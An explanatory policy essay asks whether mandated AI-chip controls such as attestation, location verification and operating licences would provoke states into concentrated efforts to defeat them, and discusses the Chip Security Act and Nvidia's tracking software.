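# Do breakable controls on AI chips provoke states into concentrated efforts to defeat them?

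## What chip controls are and what a state gains by breaking one

AI chips are processors designed for the huge volumes of arithmetic needed to train and run large AI models. Most of the advanced ones are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, and data centres use them by the thousand. Governments have unusual leverage over AI because only a handful of companies, in the United States and a few allied countries, design and manufacture these chips. Chips also have to be physically shipped, unlike model files or research papers.

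The United States uses that grip through export controls, rules that require a company to get a licence from the Commerce Department to ship certain goods to certain countries. The main target for AI chips is China. In late 2026 the Trump administration allowed sales of one Nvidia chip, the H200, to Chinese customers case by case, and the president had repeatedly said that he wanted to keep the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations out of Chinese hands. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the reasoning for controls: irresponsible actors could use advanced AI for mass surveillance, cyberattacks and designing biological weapons. Members of Congress also cite its use by the Chinese military.

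An export licence governs the sale of a chip but does little to show where the chip is a year later. Officials have no accurate and reliable way to find out, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Smugglers take advantage of this. Typically, a shell company in a third country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears, as IAPS researcher Erich Grunewald explained in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. One response is a *chip control*, a function in or attached to the chip that reports or limits who uses it, where and for what.

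Nobody has shown that any such control would hold against a determined state, but people who accept this disagree about what follows. On the concentration view, a mandate makes breaking the control a national priority, so a state pools its intelligence services and laboratories, finds one decisive break and shares it with everyone who needs it. On the price view, states already pay for this kind of work, and a control only changes what evasion costs. Both views depend on what a state would gain from a break, which varies greatly with the kind of control.

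### Three kinds of control

*Attestation* is a cryptographically signed statement by a chip about its identity and the software it runs. The manufacturer places a secret key inside each chip. When a server queries the chip, the chip returns a message signed with that key, and the server checks the signature against a certificate the manufacturer issued. Nobody can forge the signature without the key, so the server can trust the message even when the chip is in someone else's building. Google already checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and many online games use a similar method to catch cheats. For AI, CNAS would like to go further and have a chip's owner prove facts about a training run, such as how much computation it used.

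*Location verification* adds a clock to attestation. Suppose a cloud company has bought chips and promised to keep them in Kuala Lumpur. A server at a known place in the city, a "landmark" in the IAPS paper's vocabulary, sends a chip a fresh message and starts timing. The chip signs the message and sends it back. The server checks the signature, stops the clock, and halves the round trip to get the one-way time. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres a millisecond, so the chip can be no farther away than

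D = 200 × T

where T is the one-way time in milliseconds and D the distance in kilometres. If the reply comes back after 10 milliseconds, T is 5 and the chip is somewhere within 1,000 kilometres. Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, is roughly 1,900 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so this chip is not in China. With several servers the verifier draws several circles, and the chip has to be where they overlap.

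The holder of a chip can delay its reply but cannot make it arrive before the signal has covered the distance. If our company in Kuala Lumpur adds 10 milliseconds, the circle's radius grows to 2,000 kilometres and takes in Hainan, so the server can no longer clear the chip even though it is where it should be. If the chip is in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, the reply needs at least 25 milliseconds over fibre, and any added delay only widens the circle. Slowing the connection therefore can't help a smuggler pass the test, though it gives him an excuse for failing it.

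The guarantee applies only to the outer circle. Some algorithms also estimate a likely position from typical delays, and an added delay can shift that estimate. The guarantee also depends on the assumed signal speed. Internet traffic often takes indirect routes. IAPS traced a packet from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 kilometres, through Stockholm and Munich, for a straight-line distance of about 7,500. If a verifier allows for this by assuming a slower signal, an adversary could cheat the test with a private fibre line, which avoids the usual congestion and detours. Assuming the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 kilometres a millisecond, prevents this because nothing travels faster. But it makes the circles 50 per cent wider, and IAPS concluded from some trials with real connection times that chips in their declared locations would often fail the test, perhaps more than half the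 time.

If something other than the chip can sign replies in the chip's name, the clock times that signer, and the circle shows the signer's location instead of the chip's. Location verification can therefore be no stronger than the attestation it relies on.

Satellite positioning would be far more precise than timing, but the signal reaches data centres poorly, and researchers have faked it for about $200. Timing gives a rougher location but is harder to fake. IAPS estimates its precision at 10 to 1,000 kilometres, depending on the method. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the CAIS Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, gives about 50 miles (80 kilometres). That figure is precise enough to tell Malaysia from China, but barely precise enough to tell Gdansk from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, around 100 kilometres away.

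The checking side is also cheap. IAPS estimated that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer cites a larger IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. These estimates don't agree well, but a working demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips used rented Google servers, so the lower figure may not be far off.

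An *operating licence* is a renewable digital permission without which a chip stops or slows. In the CNAS design, a hardened security module on the chip checks at intervals for a current licence key, issued by the manufacturer or a regulator, and for valid, up-to-date firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip). If either check fails, the module blocks the chip. If a regulator learned that a smuggler had diverted a batch of chips, it would refuse to renew their licences, and the chips would stop working wherever they were. Some companies already sell hardware that requires a renewable licence.

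### What a break yields

A *break* is a repeatable way to make a chip control report or permit what it should not. For two of the three controls, it is easier for the chip's holder to refuse to cooperate than to find a break. IAPS distinguishes attacks that falsify a location report from attacks that block one, and the holder can block a report just by disconnecting the chip from the servers that query it.

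Under plain location verification, a chip keeps working even if it doesn't answer location checks. The CAIS Action Fund promotes this as an advantage, saying that a chip with location software would go on processing AI workloads as designed even after someone moved it. A diverted chip that stops answering can therefore still train models, but investigators may respond by visiting the registered address, questioning the buyer or telling the manufacturer to stop selling to him. Faking the location helps the holder hide the diversion. If a chip in Shenzhen appears to be in Kuala Lumpur, the reseller's record stays clean and the next shipment goes through. This helps a smuggling network, and a state that wants the network to last, but it adds no computing power to the chips the state already has.

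Breaking attestation is more general than faking a chip's location. Whoever can make a chip sign false statements can misreport its location or software, or pass off one chip as another. The largest gain would come from cheating on a kind of international agreement that does not exist yet. CNAS suggests that on-chip mechanisms could one day support such agreements, for example by letting developers credibly report training runs above a certain size. A state that had signed one and could forge the reports could train a model in secret while the other parties believed it was complying. Refusing to report would not have the same effect, because the other parties would notice.

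Breaking an operating licence turns an unusable chip into a working one. A smuggled chip won't work without a licence, so a state that can't get one must defeat the control, obtain chips that don't need a licence, or go without the computing power. Governments can also combine licensing with location checks. IAPS describes "region locking", in which a chip that cannot prove its location shuts down or loses some capability. Faking a chip's location would then gain a state as much as defeating a licence. A state's incentive to break a control depends less on whether the control exists than on what happens to the chip when the check fails.

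The gain from a break also depends on how many chips it works on. A *class break*, once found, can be repeated on every chip of the same design with little extra work. With a *per-chip break*, the attacker must redo most of the work for each chip. A class break of an operating licence would revive every diverted chip of that design, while a per-chip break that took a lot of work might revive a few hundred. Designers can influence which kind of break an attacker gets, for instance by giving every chip its own secrets.

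### Which attackers a control has to withstand

CNAS classifies the settings for chip controls by how much attackers will spend and how much they want to avoid discovery. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and strongly want to avoid discovery. IAPS, which borrows the scheme, gives American technology companies as its example. In a covertly adversarial setting, attackers will spend substantial sums but still want to keep the attempt secret. IAPS's examples are international shell companies and firms with suspicious ties to hostile governments. In an openly adversarial setting, attackers spend very large sums and do not care who finds out. IAPS puts rogue states and their intelligence agencies in this group.

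A state can move between these categories. While its buyers are still collecting chips through a front company in Southeast Asia, it has good reason to act covertly, because discovery would close the channel. Once the chips are in a data centre on its own territory, it can do what it likes with them.

This weakens one of the more practical defences, which is to make chips tamper-evident, so that interference leaves traces an inspector can find. CNAS recommends this as a feasible next step towards chips that resist tampering altogether, provided someone can occasionally inspect the hardware. An American inspector may get into a data centre in Johor, but will not get into one run by a Chinese intelligence service.

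According to the CNAS report, commercial versions of these mechanisms are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has physical possession of the hardware. A bank that runs confidential work on rented chips wants the security features to succeed, and worries about intruders or dishonest employees. In export enforcement, the attacker is the chip's holder, who can work on it without a deadline. CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading firms could develop adequate hardware security with 18 months to four years of work. That estimate covered engineering effort, and CNAS did not demonstrate that the result would stop a state.

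IAPS is similarly guarded about timing checks. It expects them to deter most adversaries, and thinks that combining them with a central chip register would make large-scale falsification impractical for most non-state attackers. But it says moderately and highly advanced adversaries could still manipulate the checks. Neither assessment rules out states defeating the controls, which is why the argument over mandates is about states.

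### What the United States is moving to require

The main bill is the Chip Security Act. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in the Senate and House in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced an amended version 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast explains the bill's purpose, saying that if the United States exports advanced chips, it needs confidence that they do not end up with the Chinese military.

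The committee's version, as Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes it, gives the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require that every covered chip going abroad have a "chip security mechanism" that can verify whether someone has diverted it. The original bill allowed 180 days. The term is broader than it sounds. A fuller text from the following June, in Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, accepts any of the following:

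- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site;
- periodic statements by a US-headquartered company, or another that Commerce trusts, that it can account for all its chips (the bill calls these "attestations", but they are a company's word and involve no signature from the chip);
- location verification by timed messages from a trusted server, using software or firmware;
- anything else that Commerce finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

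Commerce chooses among these and may vary the choice by region and company. Two of the named options put nothing on the chip, so they would leave no chip control to break. An evader would target the auditor instead. Rehman, a self-described layperson, points out that periodic inspections may be announced, and a site with notice can move things before the inspectors arrive.

Stronger mechanisms would come later, if at all. Commerce has two years from enactment to assess possible enhancements, and up to two more to require them if it chooses. Rehman puts the worst-case wait at about four years, or until the end of 2030 if the bill is enacted in December 2026. The June text requires the assessment to estimate the cost of tampering with chips or otherwise circumventing the mechanisms at scale. The price view depends on nearly the same estimate, but on this timetable Congress would receive it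 a year after the first mandate took effect.

The Act does not ban kill switches, although the CAIS Action Fund, one of its supporters, describes it as explicitly forbidding them. The clause the Fund quotes, which also appears in the June text, is a rule of interpretation. Under that clause, nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or a form of location verification that needs physical changes to the hardware. A neighbouring clause leaves Commerce's other export-control powers untouched, so the Act neither requires nor outlaws operating licences. The near-term mandate therefore covers the kind of control that a state gains least by defeating, since doing so only helps hide chips that would compute anyway.

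The June text is also less strict than the March one in places. It says the final rule "may include", where the March text has "includes", a duty to report evidence of tampering and chips whose location the mechanism fails to confirm. It also lets Commerce waive the requirements on grounds of competitiveness and national security, after notifying Congress.

For most of 2026 it was unclear whether any of this would become law. Huizenga apparently meant his amendment for the annual defence bill, and in late November Kasanmascheff reported in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that lawmakers from both parties wanted to use that bill to tighten restrictions on chip exports to China. A scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had already raised the pressure on Congress, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) describe the bipartisan push that followed in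 *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. In early December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last of the necessary lawmakers to approve attaching the Act to the final defence package, Eastland reported in *Business Standard*, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said the chip bills had undergone "minimal changes", but negotiators had not yet released the final text, so it was unclear which wording on reporting and waivers had survived. Congress also still had to pass the package, as it has every year for half a century.

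On 30 November 2026, a few days before Scott acted, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software. The software verifies which chips an operator has and where they are, for audits by the Commerce Department, and Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. A year earlier, Nvidia had presented it as an optional tool for monitoring temperature, power use and faults.

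Nvidia's location verification software combines two of the three controls and leaves out the operating licence. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on its servers. According to Nvidia, the agent collects evidence about each GPU and signs it with certificates held on the device. The software estimates location from server data and communication delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research group, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, as reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). When Reuters asked about the software, Nvidia replied that no feature of its GPUs lets the company or anyone else disable them remotely, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's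 new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*.

TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* noted that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement and has not disclosed how it will enforce the rule or what happens to a company that ignores it. Since the agent runs on the operator's own servers, an operator who wants to hide can presumably remove it. Nvidia would notice that the agent had stopped reporting, but the GPUs would keep working.

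## The case that a mandate draws a concentrated effort

Anyone who runs a server can delete a program from it, so escaping Nvidia's present software takes no national effort. The concentration view is about controls that are harder to get rid of, and about what a state does when many of its companies run into the same one. In its strongest form the argument has six steps:

1. A mandate puts the same mechanism on every exported chip.
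2. Everyone in the target state who uses these chips then faces the same obstacle.
3. Because so many important users share the obstacle, removing it becomes the state's business.
4. The state pools its intelligence services, laboratories and companies.
5. The pooled effort succeeds where separate efforts would have failed.
6. The state shares the result with everyone who needs it.

No published author appears to make this whole argument, which is reconstructed here from parts that different people have argued.

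The security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) came closest to making this case. He compared chip controls to the digital locks on copyrighted media, then considered the iPhone, whose security hardware has largely withstood attack in recent years. He did not find the iPhone's record reassuring, because defeating an export control would do far more damage than unlocking a phone. He wrote that anyone who wants to bypass a chip control will invest "significantly more resources" than iPhone hackers, and that designers should assume these attackers will find and exploit any flaw. He concluded that a control must be "near perfect" to have long-term value.

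O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make a similar point more cautiously in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which draws on a 2024 workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They think AI developers, governments and others "may be strongly motivated" to tamper with the chips, because secretly evading a control could bring significant economic or military advantages. Gabriel Kulp had earlier proposed operating licences for AI chips with colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, so the warning comes from people who would like chip controls to work.

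These authors support the claim that a state would try hard to defeat the controls. They give much less support to the claim that a mandate would unite the separate parts of a state in that effort, which is what distinguishes the concentration view from ordinary pessimism about security.

### How large a concentrated effort is

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study of how to protect trained AI models from theft, provides a usable measure of effort. It sorts attacks into five categories by the staff, time, money and infrastructure behind them. The top three categories are relevant here.

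| Category | Staff | Time | Budget | How common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal syndicate | 10 | several months | up to $1 million | many well-known criminal hacker groups |
| Standard operation by a leading state | 100 | a year | up to $10 million | leading states can run more than 100 a year |
| Top-priority operation by a leading state | 1,000 | years | up to $1 billion | a handful |

Two years later, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report on protecting the techniques behind AI models, reprinted the same figures.

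If "years" means three, a top-priority state operation uses 30 times the labour of a standard one and up to 100 times the money. RAND also assumes that the staff of a top-priority operation have expertise years ahead of the public state of the art. But a state can spend a lot without concentrating its effort, since a hundred standard operations at the full $10 million each would cost $1 billion, the ceiling for one top-priority operation. An effort is therefore *concentrated* when a state makes breaking one chip control one of its few top-priority operations instead of one of its many standard ones.

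RAND drew up these categories for thieves who must break into someone else's company. A chip's holder already has the chip, so he can spend his whole budget on attacking the hardware. He may therefore need less than RAND's figures suggest to get the same result.

### What each step needs to be true

The steps depend on one another. If each had an 80 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, the chance that all of them hold would be about one in four.

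The Chip Security Act might not put the same mechanism on every chip, because Commerce may vary its choice by region. If Commerce chose auditors in Malaysia and timed messages in the Gulf, a state with buyers in both places would have two smaller problems, and a laboratory could help it defeat only the timed messages.

Uniformity could still come from the market. Nvidia dominates the design of advanced AI chips, and it is already imposing one program on its neocloud customers outside the United States. The company could probably go further. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman and co-sponsor of the Act, said Nvidia representatives had reacted to its tracking measures with "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia put nothing in writing, Foster said, and it did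 not respond to requests to confirm his account. A mandate that covered only Nvidia would leave another gap, though. Rohlf points out that unless every chip under the export rules carries the control, an adversary will take the easiest route to the computing power.

The control is a common obstacle only if it hinders the people who use the chips. Plain location verification mostly hinders resellers, whereas an operating licence or region locking would take computing power away from every holder of a diverted chip, perhaps all in the same month.

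How much that hurts depends on what else the users can get, and Congress is trying to close off several alternatives. The AI Overwatch Act, which negotiators have attached to the same defence package, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and try to stop Chinese AI firms from renting advanced chips in overseas data centres, Eastland reported. A Commerce rule from November took a first step against such renting. Each alternative that closes makes diverted chips more valuable, so a control that disabled them would matter to more people. The pressure for a joint response would therefore come partly from the other export rules, not only from the mechanism on the chip.

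Even then, the state has to decide to take on the work of defeating the control. Companies often keep a workaround to themselves because it gives them an edge over competitors, and officials have other uses for their best people. RAND says that even the most advanced states run top-priority operations only infrequently, so an effort against a chip control would have to displace another priority. Rohlf offers some evidence that China might make this a priority. It had signalled that it would start 18 or more semiconductor projects in 2024, which he takes as a sign that it will put large sums into overcoming the export rules. This shows a state treating access to chips as a national matter, but the projects are for making chips, and heavy spending on factories doesn't show an interest in defeating controls on chips.

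The case for pooling effort is that defeating a control takes a variety of skills. Rohlf expects a state to target the chips, the control's source code and the devices of the engineers who wrote it. O'Gara and colleagues note that an attack on location verification could target the chip, the servers that query it or the timing of the messages, and that an internet provider's help could make such attacks easier. A chip laboratory can't recruit an engineer in California, and an intelligence service may not have the best microscopes, so a state that can direct both, along with its internet providers, has an advantage over any of them alone.

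RAND's definitions weaken this argument somewhat. A standard operation already includes people from several professions, legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. A state can therefore combine skills without declaring a national priority, and declaring one mostly adds size, time and rarer expertise. The state also has to overcome its own agencies' habits. An intelligence service, for example, may prefer to work alone because it risks losing its methods if it lends them to a commercial laboratory.

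The pooled effort also has to do better than several separate ones. For getting through physical hardware security, RAND gives a criminal syndicate up to a 20 per cent chance of success, a standard state operation 20 to 40 per cent, and a top-priority operation 40 to 60 per cent. So concentration helps, but perhaps less than one would expect for 100 times the money. Take the middle of the range for a standard operation, 30 per cent. If two such operations succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

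1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51

This matches the middle of the range for a top-priority operation, at a fiftieth of the budget.

That sum is weakest in assuming that the teams succeed or fail independently. If a control defeats a 100-person team because the team was unlucky, a second team has a fair chance. If it defeats them because the work needs equipment or knowledge that no team of that size can have, a tenth team will also fail, and only a much larger effort can succeed. The concentration view depends on the second case. The scores are also rough, since they represent a loose consensus among experts who disagreed more about states than about weaker attackers. They describe thefts of model weights, in which the attacker usually has few chances to handle the hardware. Rohlf thinks that physical attacks are "usually not insurmountable" for a state that can obtain many of the chips, which a state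 with a smuggling network can do.

Concentration therefore matters only for controls of middling strength. A smuggler's technician will beat a weak enough control without the state's involvement, and even a state will fail against a strong enough one. The concentration view assumes that real controls will fall in between, where a state can succeed only by making a special effort.

Last, the state has to share what it finds, and whether it can depends on the kind of break. Rohlf says that the cost of an attack should grow at least in proportion to the number of chips, which would rule out a class break. Designers can also stop users from sharing licences. O'Gara and colleagues describe licences that each name one chip, so that a copy is useless on any other. The attacker then has to defeat the chips, and the state shares a method or a service instead of licences.

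The more people a state tells about a class break, the sooner the manufacturer will hear of it (whether the manufacturer could then repair the chips is a separate dispute). A state might avoid this by treating the chips at a central site and handing them back, so that users never learn the method. Or it might tell only its military and a few favoured laboratories. Sharing the break with so few would still be serious, but it would not give every chip user in the country the benefit expected from the full chain.

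On the price view, this chain first fails in the middle, because states already run such operations and a mandate would give them little new reason to act. But a mandate could do harm even if parts of the chain fail. If a single laboratory found a class break and shared it with the right people, it would do much the same damage as a national programme.

### The industry's objection

Chip companies also oppose mandates, and one of their arguments sounds like the concentration view. They argue that a mandated function is itself a weakness, because criminals or hostile states could learn to exploit any channel through which outsiders query or restrict a chip. An intruder might use the function to shut down a hospital's GPUs, for example. This argument is about attacks on a chip's owner, whereas the concentration view is about owners, or the states behind them, defeating a control that a government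 relies on.

The two arguments also lead to different advice. The industry's worry would remain even if no state pooled resources to defeat the control, and the obvious response to it is to have no mandate. Someone who holds the concentration view could support a mandate once the control was good enough.

In public, the industry has put at least as much weight on feasibility and trust. The Semiconductor Industry Association, or SIA (2026), Nvidia's trade group, said in March that it could not support mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms", and that rushing them into law could undermine global trust in American chips. If Foster's account is right, Nvidia's own people say something different about feasibility in private. The concern about trust is harder to dismiss. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, published before the House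 committee's vote, argued that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify location, but that a government mandate would give the impression that American control over the technology was deepening. Foreign customers might react to that impression even if nobody attacked the mechanism.

Nvidia already sells a feature called confidential computing, which protects a customer's data while a GPU processes it, and Rohlf notes that a chip control could in theory use the same foundation. If it did, a state that broke the control might also gain a way into the data of ordinary customers, such as banks renting GPUs. The mandate would then give a foreign intelligence service a strong reason to study the feature that protects those customers, even if the government that imposed it had never considered them. The concentrated effort drawn by the mandate would thus lead to the harm the industry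 fears.

### Why a weak mandate may be worse than none

People who accept this chain of reasoning should be wary of mandating a control too early. A weak mandate gives a state a reason to start work and an easy target to practise on. Some years later, the government that imposed the mandate may need an effective control, for instance to enforce a treaty or to disable diverted chips in a crisis. By then the state has a trained team, the right equipment and possibly the break itself, so the mechanism may no longer work for these more important uses.

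The Chip Security Act's timetable fits this pattern, since a state could have about three years to work on defeating the first checks before anything stronger arrived. Someone convinced by the concentration view would fund research now and postpone deployment. O'Gara and colleagues make a compatible recommendation for other reasons. They say hardware changes take so long that researchers should start early and build tools that governments can later choose whether to use.

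The bill's sponsors take the opposite position. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Senator Cotton's office (2026) published, Cotton and Huizenga wrote that "no tool is foolproof" but that new methods would still help against smuggling. This is a good argument where smugglers are concerned, because a check that catches shell companies in Malaysia is useful even if the Chinese state could beat it. They also expect the checks to give companies greater peace of mind and open new markets. A proponent of the concentration view could fairly reply that if companies sell more chips in risky places because a check reassures them, a break exposes more chips than would have been there without the check.

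Whether a weak mandate does more harm than good comes down to a comparison. Let *B* be the benefit of the weak mandate while it lasts, *p* the probability that the government will later need a strong control, and *L* the part of the strong control's value that the state's early practice destroys. The weak mandate is worse than none if

*p* × *L* > *B*

Suppose the weak mandate prevents the diversion of 50,000 chips (all figures here are invented). A strong control would later deny a state the use of 400,000 chips, but the state's early practice at defeating the weak control cuts this to 200,000, so the loss, *L*, is 200,000. If the chance of needing the strong control is 20 per cent, the expected loss is 40,000 chips and the weak mandate is worth having. If the chance is 30 per cent, the expected loss is 60,000 chips and the mandate is not worth having. On the price view, *L* is close to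 zero because the state would have been practising anyway, so a weak mandate is worth having whenever it does any good.

Even if a mandate does draw a concentrated effort, *L* could be small. Practice at defeating a software check helps a state defeat later hardware controls only if the two have something in common. They might, because location verification depends on attestation, and a later licensing scheme could well use the same signing keys. If the manufacturer redesigned that part of the chip between the two mandates, much of the early work would be wasted.

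A more basic difficulty is that a weak mandate may not provoke anyone. A location check that leaves the chip running barely hinders the state, so the state has little reason to put its best people on defeating it. The argument works best against a control that is both easy to break and burdensome, such as an operating licence rushed out on top of existing software security. The Act does not require such a control in its first years. The argument is strong as a warning about a badly designed kill switch, but it looks rather weak as an objection to timed messages and audits.

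Holding a control back also has a drawback, because defenders need practice too. O'Gara and colleagues' list of unsolved problems includes checking licences across hundreds of thousands of chips and verifying the location of millions without too many false alarms. Laboratory work can solve only part of these problems. A government that left its control unused until a crisis would discover the remaining faults when they could do the most harm.

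## The case that states already make the effort and a control changes its price

Holding a control back to deny a state practice makes sense only if the state's experts would otherwise have had nothing to practise on. Supporters of the price view think they already have plenty. Their case comes down to three claims:

1. Leading states already keep staff and laboratories for breaking secure hardware.
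2. AI chips are already among the targets, because the features a chip control would use also protect AI models and customers' data.
3. A mandate therefore adds little to a state's effort, while it makes evasion dearer, slower or easier to detect.

Published arguments mostly address how controls affect evasion. But a control could make evasion harder and still provoke a state into a national effort to defeat the control, so this case also depends on the claim that states already make such an effort.

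### Why a mandate might add little effort

The claim about staff and laboratories concerns *baseline effort*, meaning what a state would spend on breaking secure hardware if no chip control were mandated. Chipmakers run failure-analysis laboratories, where engineers open up faulty chips to find out what went wrong, and the same equipment can be used to get past a chip's defences. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 ways to govern AI through hardware, assumes that hostile states have access to such laboratories.

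If a state already has this staff, a mandate would not necessarily lead it to hire more people. Officials can give chip controls higher priority and another target lower priority. RAND estimates that a leading state can run more than 100 standard operations a year, so a team of 100 people working on a chip control would be one operation among more than 100. The state would still be making a new effort against the control, but not a concentrated one.

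The claim that AI chips are already targets depends on proposed controls using security features the chips already have. The IAPS paper on location verification proposed signing location checks with the H100's security features, which Nvidia sells as confidential computing. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) likewise proposes adapting existing corporate security features for national security.

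AI companies want these features strengthened because they worry about theft of model weights, the numbers that encode what a trained model has learned. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) says that "much of the threat model is the same" for protecting weights and for chip controls. It adds that the H100's protections cannot stop an attacker with physical access, whether an insider at an American AI laboratory or a foreign adversary with smuggled chips. A state that wants to steal American models therefore already has a reason to study the hardware that a chip control would rely on. The overlap may grow. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that a group of chip-producing states build anti-theft features into their most advanced chips, and suggests location verification and remote enforcement as further requirements.

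But thieves and smugglers need different things from a break. Someone stealing model weights may need to defeat only a few chips once, because he can then copy the weights indefinitely, so even a laborious per-chip break would be good enough. Someone reviving 10,000 smuggled chips has to repeat the work 10,000 times unless he has a class break, which works on every chip of that type. So a state's existing work might consist largely of methods that are useful for espionage and nearly useless against an operating licence. A mandate would then create demand for a kind of break the state had not been looking for. The existing work would still help, since a team that has defeated one chip knows a good deal about the others, but even if the chips are already targets, that doesn't by itself show that a mandate adds little.

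### What a control does to the price of evasion

Evasion currently takes little time or money. According to CNAS, a smuggler can usually set up a shell company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it and add it to the official blacklist. One smuggler reportedly installed 2,400 AI chips in a Malaysian data centre to fool inspectors before shipping them to China.

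Avellar and Grunewald (2026) argue in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that a check can be valuable even if people can evade it, so long as it makes evasion more costly. They expect that any single check can be evaded, and recommend layering several. Timed messages would provide continuous monitoring for anomalies, video inspections would follow up, and inspectors would visit the riskiest sites.

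An alleged fraud shows how combining two kinds of check makes smuggling harder. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the scheme involved replacing the missing servers with non-working replicas that carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant impersonated an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Such replicas might satisfy an inspector who only reads labels, but they could not answer a timed message, because they contain no working chip to sign the reply. A smuggler who had learned to fake the replies would still need something to show an inspector. Anyone facing both checks has to carry out both frauds and keep two sets of accomplices quiet.

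The Chip Security Act doesn't guarantee this benefit, since the June text lets Commerce accept a single method. Timed messages also provide little information about chips in transit or in a warehouse, before anyone has switched them on. Every method in Avellar and Grunewald's paper detects violations without preventing them, so the checks make evasion harder only if someone investigates the results.

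Delaying a break can be as useful as making it more expensive, because AI chips become outdated quickly. A state that takes two years to find a break gets chips that are two years older. Hendrycks and colleagues add that designers can build better security into each new generation, so the share of chips that are hard to misuse grows as companies replace old ones. A state that wanted to keep up would have to keep spending money on new breaks.

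Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm supports the Chip Security Act. His co-authors are Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who was then running the data company Scale AI. They want chips to report their location, require regular authorisation and lock themselves if someone moves or tampers with them. The aim is to reduce the expected number of *working* smuggled chips. In an invented example, the features would succeed if they cut that number from 100,000 to 60,000. Hendrycks and his co-authors do not expect perfect security, and they say the features are not a complete replacement for export controls.

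This is a sensible way to judge a control, but the strategy was written mainly with terrorist groups and small pariah states in mind. The same authors call it implausible that AI companies could secure their secrets against superpowers, which is a related problem. We can learn little about how a superpower would respond to an imperfect control from their argument that one is worth having.

### Different standards for different attackers

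Ansari sets separate standards for companies, other non-state groups and states, asking what a particular attacker could do and what the control has to achieve against that attacker. Policy writers often treat whether a chip is tamper-proof as a yes-or-no question.

Commercial actors want to escape licensing costs or reporting duties. They would mostly look for software weaknesses or arrange their work so that monitoring misses it. Ansari thinks existing techniques, some already on the H100, can in principle deal with these actors. The RAND researchers whom Ansari cites are more guarded, and think these features make circumvention harder but don't fully prevent it.

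Well-resourced non-state groups could also attack the hardware with equipment that anyone can buy, working in places where the local authorities tolerate them. Ansari expects them to do this selectively, not on an industrial scale.

States with specialised laboratories could use much more demanding methods to defeat individual chips. Ansari argues that even these states could not plausibly have the resources to defeat thousands of chips one at a time, and that a state compromising the supply chain is a greater danger. A hidden weakness introduced during design, manufacture or packaging would affect a whole production run.

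Ansari's standard for commercial and non-state actors is that circumventing a control should cost more than complying with it. For states, the standard is that tampering should leave evidence that someone can detect later by inspecting the chips or finding discrepancies in a register.

The cost standard works well for a cloud company that would rather not report its customers, because the company can obey the rule at a known price and will do so if cheating costs more. A Chinese laboratory, however, cannot lawfully buy Nvidia's newest chips at any price. Even the weaker H200 may be out of reach, since Nvidia says it has stopped selling licensed H200s to China, as Eastland reported in December. For such a laboratory, the standard has to compare evasion with its next-best source of computing power, such as Chinese chips or rented computers abroad. If Congress closes some of those routes, as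 it is trying to, the laboratory will accept a higher price for evasion, and a control that was expensive enough to defeat last year may not be this year.

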